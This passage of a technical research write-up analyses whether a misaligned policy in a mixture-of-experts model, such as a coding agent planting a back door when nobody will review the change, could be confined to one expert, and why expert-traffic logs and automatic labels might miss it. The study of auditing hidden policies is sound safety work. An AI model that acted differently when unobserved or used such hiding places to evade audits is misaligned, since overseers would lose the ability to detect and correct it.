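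### Sharing an expert with ordinary text

When a model routes each token to 8 of 64 experts, each expert processes 12.5 percent of tokens on average. Suppose that one token in a million comes from a narrow context, and that all such tokens go to one expert that processes this average share. Of every million tokens, the expert processes 125,000, and one of those comes from the narrow context, which is 8 in a million of the expert's tokens. The same calculation gives 4 in a million for a Mixtral expert and 32 in a million for a DeepSeek-V3 expert.

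He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, show how traffic affects learning. If the router selects expert $i$ with probability $p_i$, the average gradient for the expert's parameters $\theta_i$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} L = p_i\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,Z_i \mid \text{expert } i \text{ selected}\,\right],$$

where $Z_i$ is the gradient from a single token and is proportional to the expert's gate weight on that token. In the example with 64 experts, each narrow-context token would need a gradient about 125,000 times as large as an ordinary one for the context to contribute as much in total as ordinary text does.

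Low gate weights on ordinary text reduce this imbalance. Suppose a DeepSeek-V3 expert receives an even share of tokens, with a gate weight of 0.3 percent on ordinary tokens and an average of one eighth in the narrow context. The ordinary tokens it receives outnumber those from the context by 31,250 to 1, but weighting each token by its gate weight lowers the ratio to about 700 to 1. If the expert's original score on ordinary tokens were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the ratio would fall to about 7 to 1. But its score would then have to rise very sharply whenever the context appeared. Ordinary text would also keep training the expert, however slowly, and as it became more useful on that text, training would tend to raise its score there.

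At any of these ratios, a policy could still survive training on ordinary text. Balancing exposes the expert to gradient from ordinary tokens, but an expert has millions of parameters, and those tokens may barely change the ones that the narrow context uses. If the policy survived inside an expert that mostly does something else, it wouldn't be isolated in the sense used here, and removing the expert would also damage ordinary abilities.

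For the narrow context to supply even half of an expert's tokens, the expert could receive at most two of every million tokens, 1/62,500 of an even share. An expert used this rarely would also learn little. OLMoE trained on 5.1 trillion tokens, so an expert selected only in a one-in-a-million context would have processed about 5 million tokens, fewer than one for each of its parameters.

### Balance within a sequence or across a whole batch

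How much the router can concentrate one kind of context on a single expert also depends on the set of tokens over which training measures balance. Large training runs split each batch into micro-batches, which different processors handle. Qiu and colleagues point out that common training software computes the balancing loss within each micro-batch and then averages the results. A micro-batch often holds only a few sequences from one domain, so the loss pushes the router to spread even a single page of code over all experts.

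Qiu and colleagues instead add up the selection counts from all processors before computing the loss, so only the global batch has to be balanced. This improved all three models they trained, which had 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters. In the smallest, trained on 400 billion tokens, perplexity fell from 7.383 with balancing over 2 sequences to 7.199 over 512.

Qiu and colleagues also found that global-batch balancing made experts more specialized. Many experts had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics, whereas with micro-batch balancing none exceeded 0.15 on the code, mathematics or English literature tested. In a control run, they computed the balancing loss on small random samples from the whole batch. Perplexity was 8.041, close to the 8.038 for full global balancing and well below the 8.167 for micro-batches of the same size, which showed that the variety of the tokens mattered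 more than their number.

DeepSeek found a similar difference between two models with 16 billion parameters. The model balanced with the bias method, which measures balance over the whole batch, had more uneven expert loads across three domains of text than the model balanced with a loss. In models with 1 billion parameters, validation loss was 2.258 with balancing within each sequence and 2.253 with either the bias method or a batch-wide balancing loss. So the scope of balancing seems to explain the difference better than the choice between a balancing loss and a bias.

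Balancing load across more sequences makes it easier for an expert to specialize in a common domain such as mathematics, because the expert can process many tokens from that domain and few from others while its overall share stays even. A context that accounts for one token in a million can't fill an even share, so its expert must also process ordinary tokens. This is true even if the router sends every token from that context to the same expert, which balancing within each sequence would discourage.

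Many recent setups combine batch-wide and per-sequence balancing. DeepSeek-V3 adds a loss within each sequence, weighted at 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses the bias method without a batch-wide loss and adds a sequence loss weighted at 0.001. The Beam model also has a sequence loss. In a layer with 256 experts, one idle expert adds only about 0.0000004 to DeepSeek's weighted sequence loss, so in practice only the bias protects against idleness.

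The balancing loss can also change which features of the text affect routing. Wang and colleagues analyzed a simplified case in which every hidden state is the sum of a shared vector $\mu$ and a part that differs between tokens, $h_t = \mu + \xi_t$. If the scores are small, the softmax is roughly linear, and the differing parts average out over many tokens. Average expert use is then even only if the router gives the shared vector nearly the same score for every expert:

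$$W\mu \approx c\,(1, 1, \dots, 1)^{\top}.$$

Adding the same number to all scores changes neither the softmax nor the top-k choice, so the shared vector no longer affects routing. Because the proof uses a simplified loss and leaves out next-token prediction, a real router should show only part of this effect.

Wang and colleagues did find signs of it in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing loss. Past layer 11, the hidden states of different tokens became more alike while the router's outputs did not, and the router responded less to the shared direction. They found no such pattern in Trinity-Mini or Moonlight, which balance traffic without such a loss. The comparison with Trinity-Mini is imperfect because that model also used a different optimizer, and its hidden states didn't become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

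If "nobody will review this change" marks every token of a document, balancing within that document pushes the router to ignore the marker. Global-batch balancing creates little of this pressure, because the marker appears on so few of the batch's tokens. Such documents would be so rare that the router would get little direct training on them under either method. But a router balanced within micro-batches may learn to ignore document-wide signals in general, which would make it harder to confine the policy to one expert in a context the router has never seen.

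### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most of these safeguards are used during pretraining. According to *ReLibra* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), developers remove balancing losses and routing biases during reinforcement learning because pretraining has already shaped the experts. Reinforcement learning also tends to use narrower data, such as mathematics and code. As a result, expert loads become more skewed and less stable, even within one domain.

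Jin and colleagues trained three models with 30 to 235 billion parameters on a mix of reasoning, coding and instruction-following tasks. In most cases, more than half of the busiest experts changed from one micro-batch to the next. Traffic therefore shifts quickly, and an expert that gets few tokens in a batch of mathematics may get many in the next batch of code. But we can infer little from this about how long any expert stays idle.

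Reports on reinforcement learning may still use "load balancing" to mean spreading work evenly across processors. Jin and colleagues move experts between processors and copy the busy ones so that no processor has to wait. *Harnessing Routing Foresight for Micro-step-level MoE load balancing in RL Post-training* (2026) describes the same two techniques. Neither technique sends more tokens to an idle expert.

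Some reinforcement learning systems also use *routing replay*. They record which experts the model selected while it generated a response, then use the same experts to compute the update. In the version that *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyzes, the gate weights come from the current router but the list of experts stays fixed. An expert that the model didn't select during generation receives no gradient from that response, even if the router would select it by the time of the update. If the training prompts never evoke the narrow context, replay can't add that context's expert to the update.

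Practice in supervised fine-tuning varies more. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* includes runs that train the router through a small adapter with a balancing loss. Another method it compares updates only the last layer's experts and router, which leaves every expert in the earlier layers unchanged from pretraining. When a router is frozen, routing can still shift as the hidden states change, but training can't correct the router directly if an expert loses traffic.

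He and colleagues reverse the purpose of the bias. Their method gradually lowers the biases of experts that contribute little to the new task, making them less and less active, and keeps two other experts always selected. On four reasoning benchmarks, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 70.2 with this method and 66.3 with ordinary fine-tuning. Developers therefore have a reason to adopt methods that leave some experts nearly unused.

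An expert that gets little traffic can still hold something important. When He et al. kept only the most-used 75 percent of experts in gpt-oss and a DeepSeek coding model, performance dropped by more than 10 percent. The benchmarks measured useful knowledge, so this isn't evidence of hidden policies.

Low traffic protects an expert from change more when the training run is short. In a fine-tuning run of 100 million tokens, an expert with a traffic share of 12.5 percent gets gradient from 12.5 million tokens, while one with a share of one in a million gets it from about 100. But a short run also gives the router little time to move away from the balance it learned in pretraining. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.66 million for pretraining. Experiments by Qiu and colleagues also suggest that learned routing patterns are hard to undo. When they switched a model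 from micro-batch to global-batch balancing a tenth of the way through training, its perplexity fell only to 7.283, compared with 7.199 for global-batch balancing from the start.

The simplest test for a given model is to run the same varied text through its pretrained and final versions and compare each expert's traffic share and average gate weight. An expert that had an even share after pretraining but later lost nearly all of it is a better candidate for containing an isolated policy than one that was always rarely used, because it has had enough training to learn a policy and may have received little correction since.

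## What experts have been found to specialize in

Load balancing gives most experts a steady supply of ordinary tokens, so an expert that handles a narrow context will usually handle other tokens too. Which other tokens it handles depends on how training divided the work among experts. Researchers have reported experts that specialize in particular tokens, parts of speech, topics and small tasks. The two most detailed studies, both from 2026, seem to contradict each other.

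### Tokens, grammar and topics

Early analyses found that routing depended mostly on the token itself. In an OpenMoE model with 32 experts per layer, tokens such as "ed" and "an" went to the same few experts whatever text surrounded them. Similar words also tended to share an expert. One expert's most frequent tokens included "have", "has" and "had", and another's included "can", "will" and "would". A third expert seemed to favor code and mathematics because it mainly favored the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both. These results came from the model's third mixture-of-experts layer, and token identity matters most in early layers.

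Jiang and colleagues tested whether Mixtral's experts specialize by topic, using the Pile, a large public text collection with labelled parts such as scientific papers and code. According to Lasy and colleagues, Jiang's team found no obvious pattern by topic and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely. Mixtral may not be representative of other models, because its developers reportedly started from a dense model and copied one feed-forward network to make all the experts in a layer, which could have kept the experts similar.

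Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested whether experts specialize in syntax, using six models and 5,000 English sentences. For each part of speech in each layer, they measured the share of tokens handled by the $k$ experts that processed the most of them, where $k$ is the number of experts the model selects for each token. This share averaged 48.8 percent in OLMoE, compared with 12.5 percent under even routing, and 50.2 percent in Mixtral, compared with 25 percent. Punctuation was especially concentrated. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts handled 84.5 percent of it.

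They also trained a small network to predict a token's part of speech from the list of experts that had processed it. Its accuracy ranged from 0.75 for OLMoE to 0.89 for Phi-3.5-MoE. Guessing each word's most common part of speech, without any routing data, gave an accuracy of 0.91. Routing carries grammatical information, but a router that responded only to word identity could produce much the same result.

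The reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek's models take the opposite view, that experts specialize in broad domains such as coding, and Herbst and colleagues cite them as the main evidence for it. Some OLMoE experts do look like this. One in the fourth layer is active mostly in legal and patent documents and promotes words such as "patents" and "inventor".

Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert $E_i$ and each part $u$, they computed a routing preference, which can be written in two equivalent ways:

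$$\frac{p(u \mid E_i)}{p(u)} = \frac{p(E_i \mid u)}{p(E_i)} .$$

The left side compares the share of the expert's tokens that come from $u$ with the share of all tokens that do. The right side compares the expert's traffic share within $u$ with its overall traffic share. A value of 1 means no preference. In gpt-oss-20b, some experts strongly preferred code or scientific papers, but most values in the early, middle and late layers examined stayed close to 1.

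Even a perfect domain expert would fall far short of isolation. An expert with an even traffic share of 12.5 percent can have a preference of at most 8, which it reaches when the router selects it for every token in a domain. If the router selected an expert for 90 percent of narrow-context tokens and one in 10,000 other tokens, that expert would have a preference of nearly 9,000 for the narrow context.

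### Experts that serve every domain

*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) looks for generalist experts. It groups the subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, into nine domains and ranks a layer's experts within each domain by average gate weight. Candidates are experts that rank in the top $k$ in more than 80 percent of the domains (at least eight of the nine). From these, the paper selects the experts with the best trade-offs between a high average rank and a stable one, and calls them the layer's "standing committee".

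Such a group is very unlikely to arise by chance. If the nine rankings were unrelated, an expert in a layer that selects 8 of 64 would meet the threshold about once in two million times. But MMLU's questions share a multiple-choice format, so an expert that responds to answer letters or question layout could qualify in every domain without having a general function. The result is also compatible with load balancing, because the ranking uses gate weights, which can differ a lot between experts with equal traffic, and because training balances traffic over the training text rather than over exam questions.

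An expert in the committee runs on every input, so it can't be reserved for a rarely used misaligned policy. It could still contain such a policy along with its other functions.

Experts outside the committee don't occupy distinct regions of hidden-state space either. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, studied three layers in each of six models, including OLMoE, Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that capture the most variation in the hidden states it receives. They divided the average distance between two experts' sets of directions by the typical variation within one expert's own inputs. A ratio well above 1 would mean that experts occupy distinct regions. The median was 0.969 and the highest was 1.060.

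The routes were still far from arbitrary. Tian and colleagues compared each token's actual experts with the same number of other experts that had similar loads. The substitutes' directions left more of the token's hidden state unexplained in all 18 layers, by a median factor of 1.28. In three of the models, they also compared a selected expert with the highest-scoring expert the router had not selected, keeping the higher-ranked experts fixed. The selected expert explained more of the hidden state in all 39 comparisons, but in DeepSeek-MoE the average advantage was only 2.6 percent of what the higher-ranked experts had left unexplained.

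The overlap suggests that if an expert were removed, other experts could take its tokens, although they might compute something different from them. It is weaker evidence about rare contexts, because features that occur only in those contexts would hardly affect directions fitted to ordinary text. An expert could overlap almost entirely with others and still be the only one that responds to such a feature.

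### Experts as specialists in small tasks

Herbst and colleagues argue that an expert performs a narrow operation, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (the markup language used for mathematical papers), and is neither a topic specialist nor a token processor. Their evidence consists of findings about single neurons, labels for whole experts, and measurements of experts' inputs and outputs.

The neuron experiments covered 12 models and 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 concepts related to LaTeX, 20 related to code, and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept. They then trained classifiers on 1 to 64 neurons from a single expert, using only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. They scored each classifier by its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction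 of its positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the fraction of true cases it finds).

In mixture-of-experts models, the best single neuron often scored nearly as well as a larger group, while dense models needed more neurons to reach similar scores. OLMoE also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Among the mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral selects the largest fraction of its experts, and its concepts were less cleanly separated than those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects only 6 percent.

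Part of this advantage may come from how Herbst and colleagues selected their results. They reported the best result for each concept anywhere in the model, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while a dense model has one network per layer. But selection would hardly explain the whole pattern, especially the small gap between one neuron and many. The experiments make it plausible that an expert can represent a concept in a single neuron, mostly separate from its other concepts.

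To label the experts, Herbst and colleagues processed 2 million tokens from the Pile in snippets of 32 tokens. For each expert, they ranked the snippets by the largest contribution the expert made to any token's hidden state, $g_i\lVert E_i(h)\rVert$. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 20 of the top 40 snippets and the words the expert promoted most, and had it write a one-sentence label. The same model then judged whether the label fitted 10 further snippets from the top 40 and 10 from other experts in the layer. They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels scored an F1 above 0.8.

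Some labels are very narrow. An expert in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran, and one in layer 14 of OLMoE completes role-playing game vocabulary. Other labels describe suffixes in chemical names or words likely to follow "and". Experts' roles also tend to change with depth, from joining word fragments in early layers to syntax, then domain knowledge, and finally formatting.

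To check whether the labels predicted behavior, Herbst and colleagues picked 30 OLMoE experts and had Gemini write 20 test sentences from each label. Each sentence had a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In most cases, the expert's contribution to the target word ranked first or in the top eight in its layer. Ranking in the top eight is weak evidence, because OLMoE selects only eight experts for each token and the others contribute nothing. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 percent of the time, close to the 87.5 percent expected for any expert that receives an even share of tokens. The router consistently selected the expert on sentences written for it, which is the more informative result.

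Herbst and colleagues also measured specialization without relying on labels. They grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related tokens. For each expert, they compared its distribution $P$ over these clusters with the average distribution $Q$ for the layer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$S = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

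Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A score of 0 means the expert matches the layer's average, and 1 means the two distributions don't overlap. Each expert has two scores, one for the tokens it receives and one for the tokens its output promotes. The table gives the results for three OLMoE experts.

| Expert's label | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
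|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

In late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts specialize in small tasks rather than broad domains. But merging clusters can only lower the score, so if the small clusters fit inside the large ones, any expert will score at least as high with 5,000 clusters as with 10, apart from sampling noise. This makes the gap weaker evidence than it looks. The differences between received and promoted tokens are more informative. The LaTeX expert receives all kinds of tokens but promotes a small group of brackets, and the role-playing expert receives mostly common connecting words. Both promote a narrow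 range of tokens when they contribute strongly, but the router selects them on a wide range of text.

### Experts as collections of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues argue that many contexts must share an expert, because text contains far more kinds of context than a layer has experts. These kinds, which they call "micro-domains", include anatomy, a particular grammatical construction or a pattern of reasoning. The feature dictionary they used for gpt-oss-20b has 131,072 entries per layer, while each layer has 32 experts. If each feature belonged to a single expert, the average expert would have 4,096 of them.

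Lasy and colleagues describe two hypotheses about which contexts share an expert. The domain specialization hypothesis is that each expert serves related contexts, so one that serves anatomy, diseases and surgery would be a medical expert. Their alternative, the superposed specialization hypothesis, is that an expert serves a collection of unrelated contexts.

They give two reasons to expect the second arrangement. First, the computations for anatomy and surgery would interfere if one expert handled both, because the topics often occur together. An expert can use the same parameters for anatomy and electronics with less confusion, since those topics rarely occur together. Second, balancing over small batches forces the router to spread each topic across experts.

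The argument proves that some experts must serve several contexts, but not that every expert must. A layer could in principle reserve one expert for a single rare context and divide everything else among the other 31, although load balancing makes this unlikely.

To test the two hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 features that contributed most distinctively to each expert's selection. A language model described each feature in words, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one coherent domain would have all its features in one group. With 20 features assigned at random to 50 equally large groups, the expected number of occupied groups is

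$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6 .$$

The averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, which puts experts in these layers about a third of the way from a random collection to a single domain. The random figure is probably a little too high, because a random collection would occupy fewer groups if the groups were unequal in size, so the experts may be even less coherent than this suggests.

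For example, one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b responds to words for bruises and other injuries, electronic components such as diodes, the last syllables of brand names, and the notation of code and mathematics. Another expert responds to both instructions in the C programming language and herbs and spices.

Selection also depends on many features at once. Lasy and colleagues predicted which experts the router in layer 20 would select, using a limited number of active features per token. The average F1 was 0.280 with one feature, 0.749 with 32, and 0.789 with 128. A single feature is usually a poor predictor of where a token will go, so a narrow context would have to change the router's scores despite many other influences.

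Combinations of experts could be more specific than single experts. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 35,960 possible sets of four experts, and Lasy and colleagues suggest that these sets may be easier to interpret. A context might have its own combination even if every expert in it also served other contexts. But a combination has no parameters of its own. The layer only adds up the contributions of its experts, so a policy stored in a combination would still have to sit in experts that are also active on ordinary text.

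### Why the two accounts disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which tokens each study uses to describe an expert. Herbst and colleagues use the snippets where the expert contributes most. They split 2 million tokens into about 62,500 snippets and base each label on 20 of the top 40, so the label describes extreme cases that may differ from what the expert usually does. Lasy and colleagues study what makes the router select an expert, and they count a token even if the expert adds almost nothing to it.

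The two groups also graded their descriptions differently.

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the description covers | The expert's strongest contributions | The features that lead to its selection |
| Test snippets per expert | 10 positive, 10 negative | 15 positive, 85 negative |
| F1 from always answering "active" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Reported F1 | Above 0.8 for most experts | 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, 0.60 for OLMoE |

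In Lasy and colleagues' test, the other group's labelling method had an average F1 of 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. On OLMoE, a simple list of each expert's 100 most common tokens did slightly better, at 0.34. About 19 percent of the OLMoE labels scored zero because they were too narrow.

Herbst and colleagues found the same problem in some of their own failures. For one OLMoE expert, 11 of the 20 snippets contained the abbreviation "i.e.", and the resulting label was about completing abbreviations. The expert also completed words such as "jungle" and "Answers", file paths and web addresses, so the label missed most of the test cases. Another label mentioned verbs of "achievement and overcoming", but the expert also responded to ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". That label had perfect precision but a recall of 0.1.

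The findings are fairly consistent with each other if experts contain parts that are easy to interpret but serve unrelated purposes. An expert can have one neuron for injuries and another for diodes, each easy to interpret, without having a single topic overall. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work on toy models, where each expert's weights kept features well separated. An expert can receive unrelated contexts from the router and still handle them separately.

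Some experts that appear to handle unrelated topics could be specializing in a function those topics share. For example, an expert that continues lists might handle recipes, circuit diagrams and legal citations, which clustering by topic would count as three domains. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by similar content or by the need for similar processing. The LaTeX expert fits the second possibility because it takes varied inputs and produces uniform output.

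Researchers still disagree about whether an expert has one main role across most of the tokens it receives. The evidence currently favors Lasy and colleagues' view that it does not, since the single-role labels predicted selection poorly on a broader sample. Their own descriptions are far from complete, though, and because they combine up to 45 features, they have more chances to match a given snippet. Repeating their cluster count with each token weighted by the length of the expert's contribution would help settle the question. If the count dropped from 11 to two or three, most of the unrelated features would belong to tokens to which the expert contributes very little.

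### What this means for a narrow context

The evidence best supports experts specializing in narrow contexts marked by a particular token or format. Routing depends strongly on token identity in early layers, punctuation goes mostly to a few experts, and many of the labels given to experts describe suffixes, delimiters or markup. If a coding agent's misaligned policy depended on a rare string in a settings file, a router could plausibly send that string to a particular expert. That expert's output would then have to carry the information that the string had appeared, because the tokens after it would look ordinary.

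Some experts also specialize in narrow topics, such as Iranian geography or role-playing games. But the label "role-playing games" can be misleading, because most of the tokens that expert receives are common words. An auditor who read only the label would greatly underestimate how much ordinary text the expert processes.

There is much less evidence that experts specialize in contexts that depend on an abstract judgment, such as "nobody will review this change". All 58 concepts that Herbst and colleagues tested concern grammar, characters, code or markup. Some of the experts they labelled respond to more abstract properties. An expert in layer 24 of Qwen3-30B-A3B is active in explanations, general truths and hypothetical scenarios on any subject, and the label for one in layer 15 of ERNIE describes cautions, restrictions and prohibitions. A reader can still recognize these properties from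 a sentence or two, whereas the absence of oversight may be clear only from facts scattered over a long conversation.

These studies reported no expert that specializes in contexts where the model appears to be unobserved, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. They could not easily have detected one, because a 32-token snippet leaves out evidence from a thousand tokens earlier and the Pile contains few transcripts of an AI agent at work.

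The same limits apply to anyone who uses automatic labels to check a model. If the narrow context makes up one token in a million, the 2 million tokens behind the labels would contain about two examples. These would affect the label only if the expert's contribution there were large enough to put them among the top 40 snippets. The method of Lasy and colleagues could also miss such a rare feature, because it ranks features by their average effect over all the tokens an expert receives, and this feature would barely change that average. Because a harmless label doesn't show that an expert is harmless, an auditor would need to add many examples of the suspected context to the text and make the snippets long enough to contain the evidence for it.

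If the superposed account is right, the expert that handles the narrow context probably handles unrelated ones too. Ordinary tests would then run that expert constantly, and its traffic would not look unusual. This makes a misaligned policy less likely to be isolated in a whole expert. But the probing results suggest that experts can keep unrelated concepts in separate neurons, so a policy might survive in a few neurons of a busy expert, where a log of expert selections would not reveal it.

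## Whether training would place a misaligned policy in one expert

Suppose a coding agent's fine-tuning data contain transcripts in which the agent plants a back door because nobody will review the change. Training on them changes whichever parameters lower the loss. The loss doesn't depend on whether the behavior is in one expert or hundreds, so confinement to one expert would have to be a side effect of how gradients flow.

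### One training step

Take one token from such a transcript. Training computes the loss on the model's prediction and passes derivatives backwards through the layers. Write $\delta$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to a layer's output, and $y = \sum_j g_j E_j(h)$ for the combined output of the selected experts. For a selected expert with parameters $\theta_i$ and score $s_i$,

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} L = g_i\,J_i^{\top}\delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = g_i\,\delta\cdot\big(E_i(h) - y\big),$$

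where $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the expert's output with respect to its parameters. The formula for the score assumes a softmax over the selected scores only, as in Mixtral and gpt-oss. If the router didn't select an expert, both derivatives are zero. In OLMoE, unselected experts' scores also get a small gradient because they enter the softmax's denominator, but the parameters inside those experts still get none.

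The score formula has the same form as that of the 1991 mixture. If giving an expert more weight would lower the loss, training raises that expert's score on this token and lowers the scores of the other selected experts by the same amount in total.

The gradient then flows back through attention and every earlier layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one token's gradient reaches 384 of the 6,144 experts and the attention weights in all 48 layers. In DeepSeek-V3, the gradient also reaches the shared experts.

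For a small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on this example falls by approximately

$$\eta \sum_m \lVert \nabla_{\theta_m} L \rVert^2,$$

where the sum runs over all parts of the model. Each part's term measures how much of the immediate learning happened there. If the 384 experts had equally large gradients and the other parts had none, each expert would account for 0.26 percent. For one expert to account for most of the learning, its squared gradient would have to exceed the sum for the rest of the model. A developer with the training data can compute these shares directly.

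### What concentrates a behavior

Routers tend to send tokens to experts that have already learned from similar tokens. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, trace this to a feature of the gradients that they call geometric coupling. An expert's input matrices and its row of the router matrix both take dot products with the hidden state $h$, so their gradients point along $h$ and differ only in scalar factors. If a step raises an expert's score on $h$, it also raises the score on any later hidden state $\tilde h$ in proportion to $h \cdot \tilde h$. The same step adjusts the expert's neurons along $h$.

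Ahrac and colleagues found signs of this coupling in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where higher router scores accompanied stronger responses from the selected experts' neurons. In OLMoE, they removed the part of the experts' input along the router's row, without changing which experts ran. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing the median control direction did. The experts evidently use the information the router uses to select them.

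Coupling helps a narrow context less than a common one, because hidden states from different contexts are similar. Suppose all hidden states have length 1, and states from the narrow context have a dot product close to 1 with each other and 0.9 with ordinary states. A step that raises the expert's score by 0.10 in the narrow context then raises it by 0.09 on ordinary text. The router's row for that expert becomes specific to the narrow context only if updates from ordinary tokens lower the expert's score on ordinary text. If the expert receives an even share of traffic, nearly all the updates accumulated in its row also come from ordinary tokens.

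One of Ahrac's experiments made routing depend only on that history by replacing the learned router in a 1-billion-parameter model with running averages of the hidden states each expert had received. Training perplexity rose only from 15.01 to 15.40, but the extra loss was large on the rarest tenth of target tokens and vanished on the most frequent ones.

A balancing loss may weaken the coupling further, because it sends gradient to every router row on every token. In two 1-billion-parameter models, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with a balancing loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias method. Ahrac and colleagues conclude that the balancing loss erodes specialization. The similarity alone is weak evidence for this, because a component shared by all rows adds the same amount to every expert's score and doesn't affect which experts are selected. Also, only the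 run with the balancing loss penalized large router scores.

The optimizer can concentrate learning more strongly in an expert that is nearly idle. Adam and its variants divide each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. In an expert that has received no gradient for many steps, this estimate has decayed to almost zero, so even one token with a small gate weight can cause a large update. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the first update moves each weight by about 0.45 times the learning rate. Momentum brings the total to nearly 6 times the learning rate over the following steps, unless the gradient is so small that the constant in Adam's denominator dominates. The same token has much less effect on the attention weights, where its gradient is one of perhaps a million in the batch.

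A nearly idle expert could therefore plausibly learn a rare behavior, but only if the router selects that expert for the tokens where the behavior occurs. Load balancing makes nearly idle experts uncommon during pretraining, though they are more likely in fine-tuning without it.

### What spreads it

Each token trains several experts in each layer, which adapt to one another's outputs. A back door also involves many tokens, which go to different experts. If Qwen3-30B-A3B routed tokens evenly and independently, the chance that no token in a 200-token reply would reach a given expert is $(1 - 1/16)^{200}$, or about 1 in 400,000. Real routing is more concentrated, but training on a long reply still updates a large part of the model.

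The attention weights get gradient from all of these tokens. Attention also gathers the evidence that nobody will review the change, so training on the transcripts can make these weights encode part of the decision about when to act.

Later training on ordinary tokens also gives the expert other functions, which prevents isolation even if the behavior survives.

### How well deliberate localization works

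Some researchers have forced particular knowledge or behavior into chosen parts of a network. Their results give a rough upper limit on how localized we should expect either to be after training that doesn't force it.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that masks gradients according to the training data. The experimenter decides which data update which parameters, so the method needs no learned router. In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, they sent the gradients for 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first the damage was not confined to virology. They then briefly retrained the model on web text and two hazardous biology examples, after which the loss was still 0.18 above its original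 value on virology text, compared with 0.03 on web text.

In a smaller experiment, Cloud and colleagues tested a policy that depended on oversight. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid with a diamond and a ghost, and it could observe whether the supervisor would see which one it reached. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost under oversight and to seek a nearby ghost otherwise. The researchers then trained a network with two experts, sending gradients from supervised episodes to a "diamond" or a "ghost" expert and training the gate to match. With only the diamond expert in use, the agent behaved better than the baselines when as few as 1 percent of the squares were under oversight. A misaligned policy can therefore be confined to one expert, but here the experimenters had labels for both behaviors, and each expert received the whole state of the game, as the 1991 experts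 did.

Gradient masking also influences learning from unlabeled data, an effect Cloud's team calls *absorption*. Once a region has learned useful features from labeled examples, it also helps predict related unlabeled ones, which leaves less error for other regions to learn from. This requires the region to run on the unlabeled examples, and absorption failed in a comparison system where separate experts handled labeled and unlabeled stories. Likewise, a rarely selected expert can't absorb anything from tokens that the router sends elsewhere.

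Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much a model learns outside the parameters assigned to a capability. Their variant, selective gradient masking, forced Spanish into one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons per layer in a 64-million-parameter model that also learned English. They deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabeled. After removing the Spanish parameters, they estimated how many Spanish tokens a standard model would need to learn as much Spanish as remained. They defined leakage as that number divided by the number of unlabeled Spanish tokens. In one run with 144 million unlabeled tokens, the model retained as much Spanish as a standard model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7 percent. Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent as long as no more than 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabeled.

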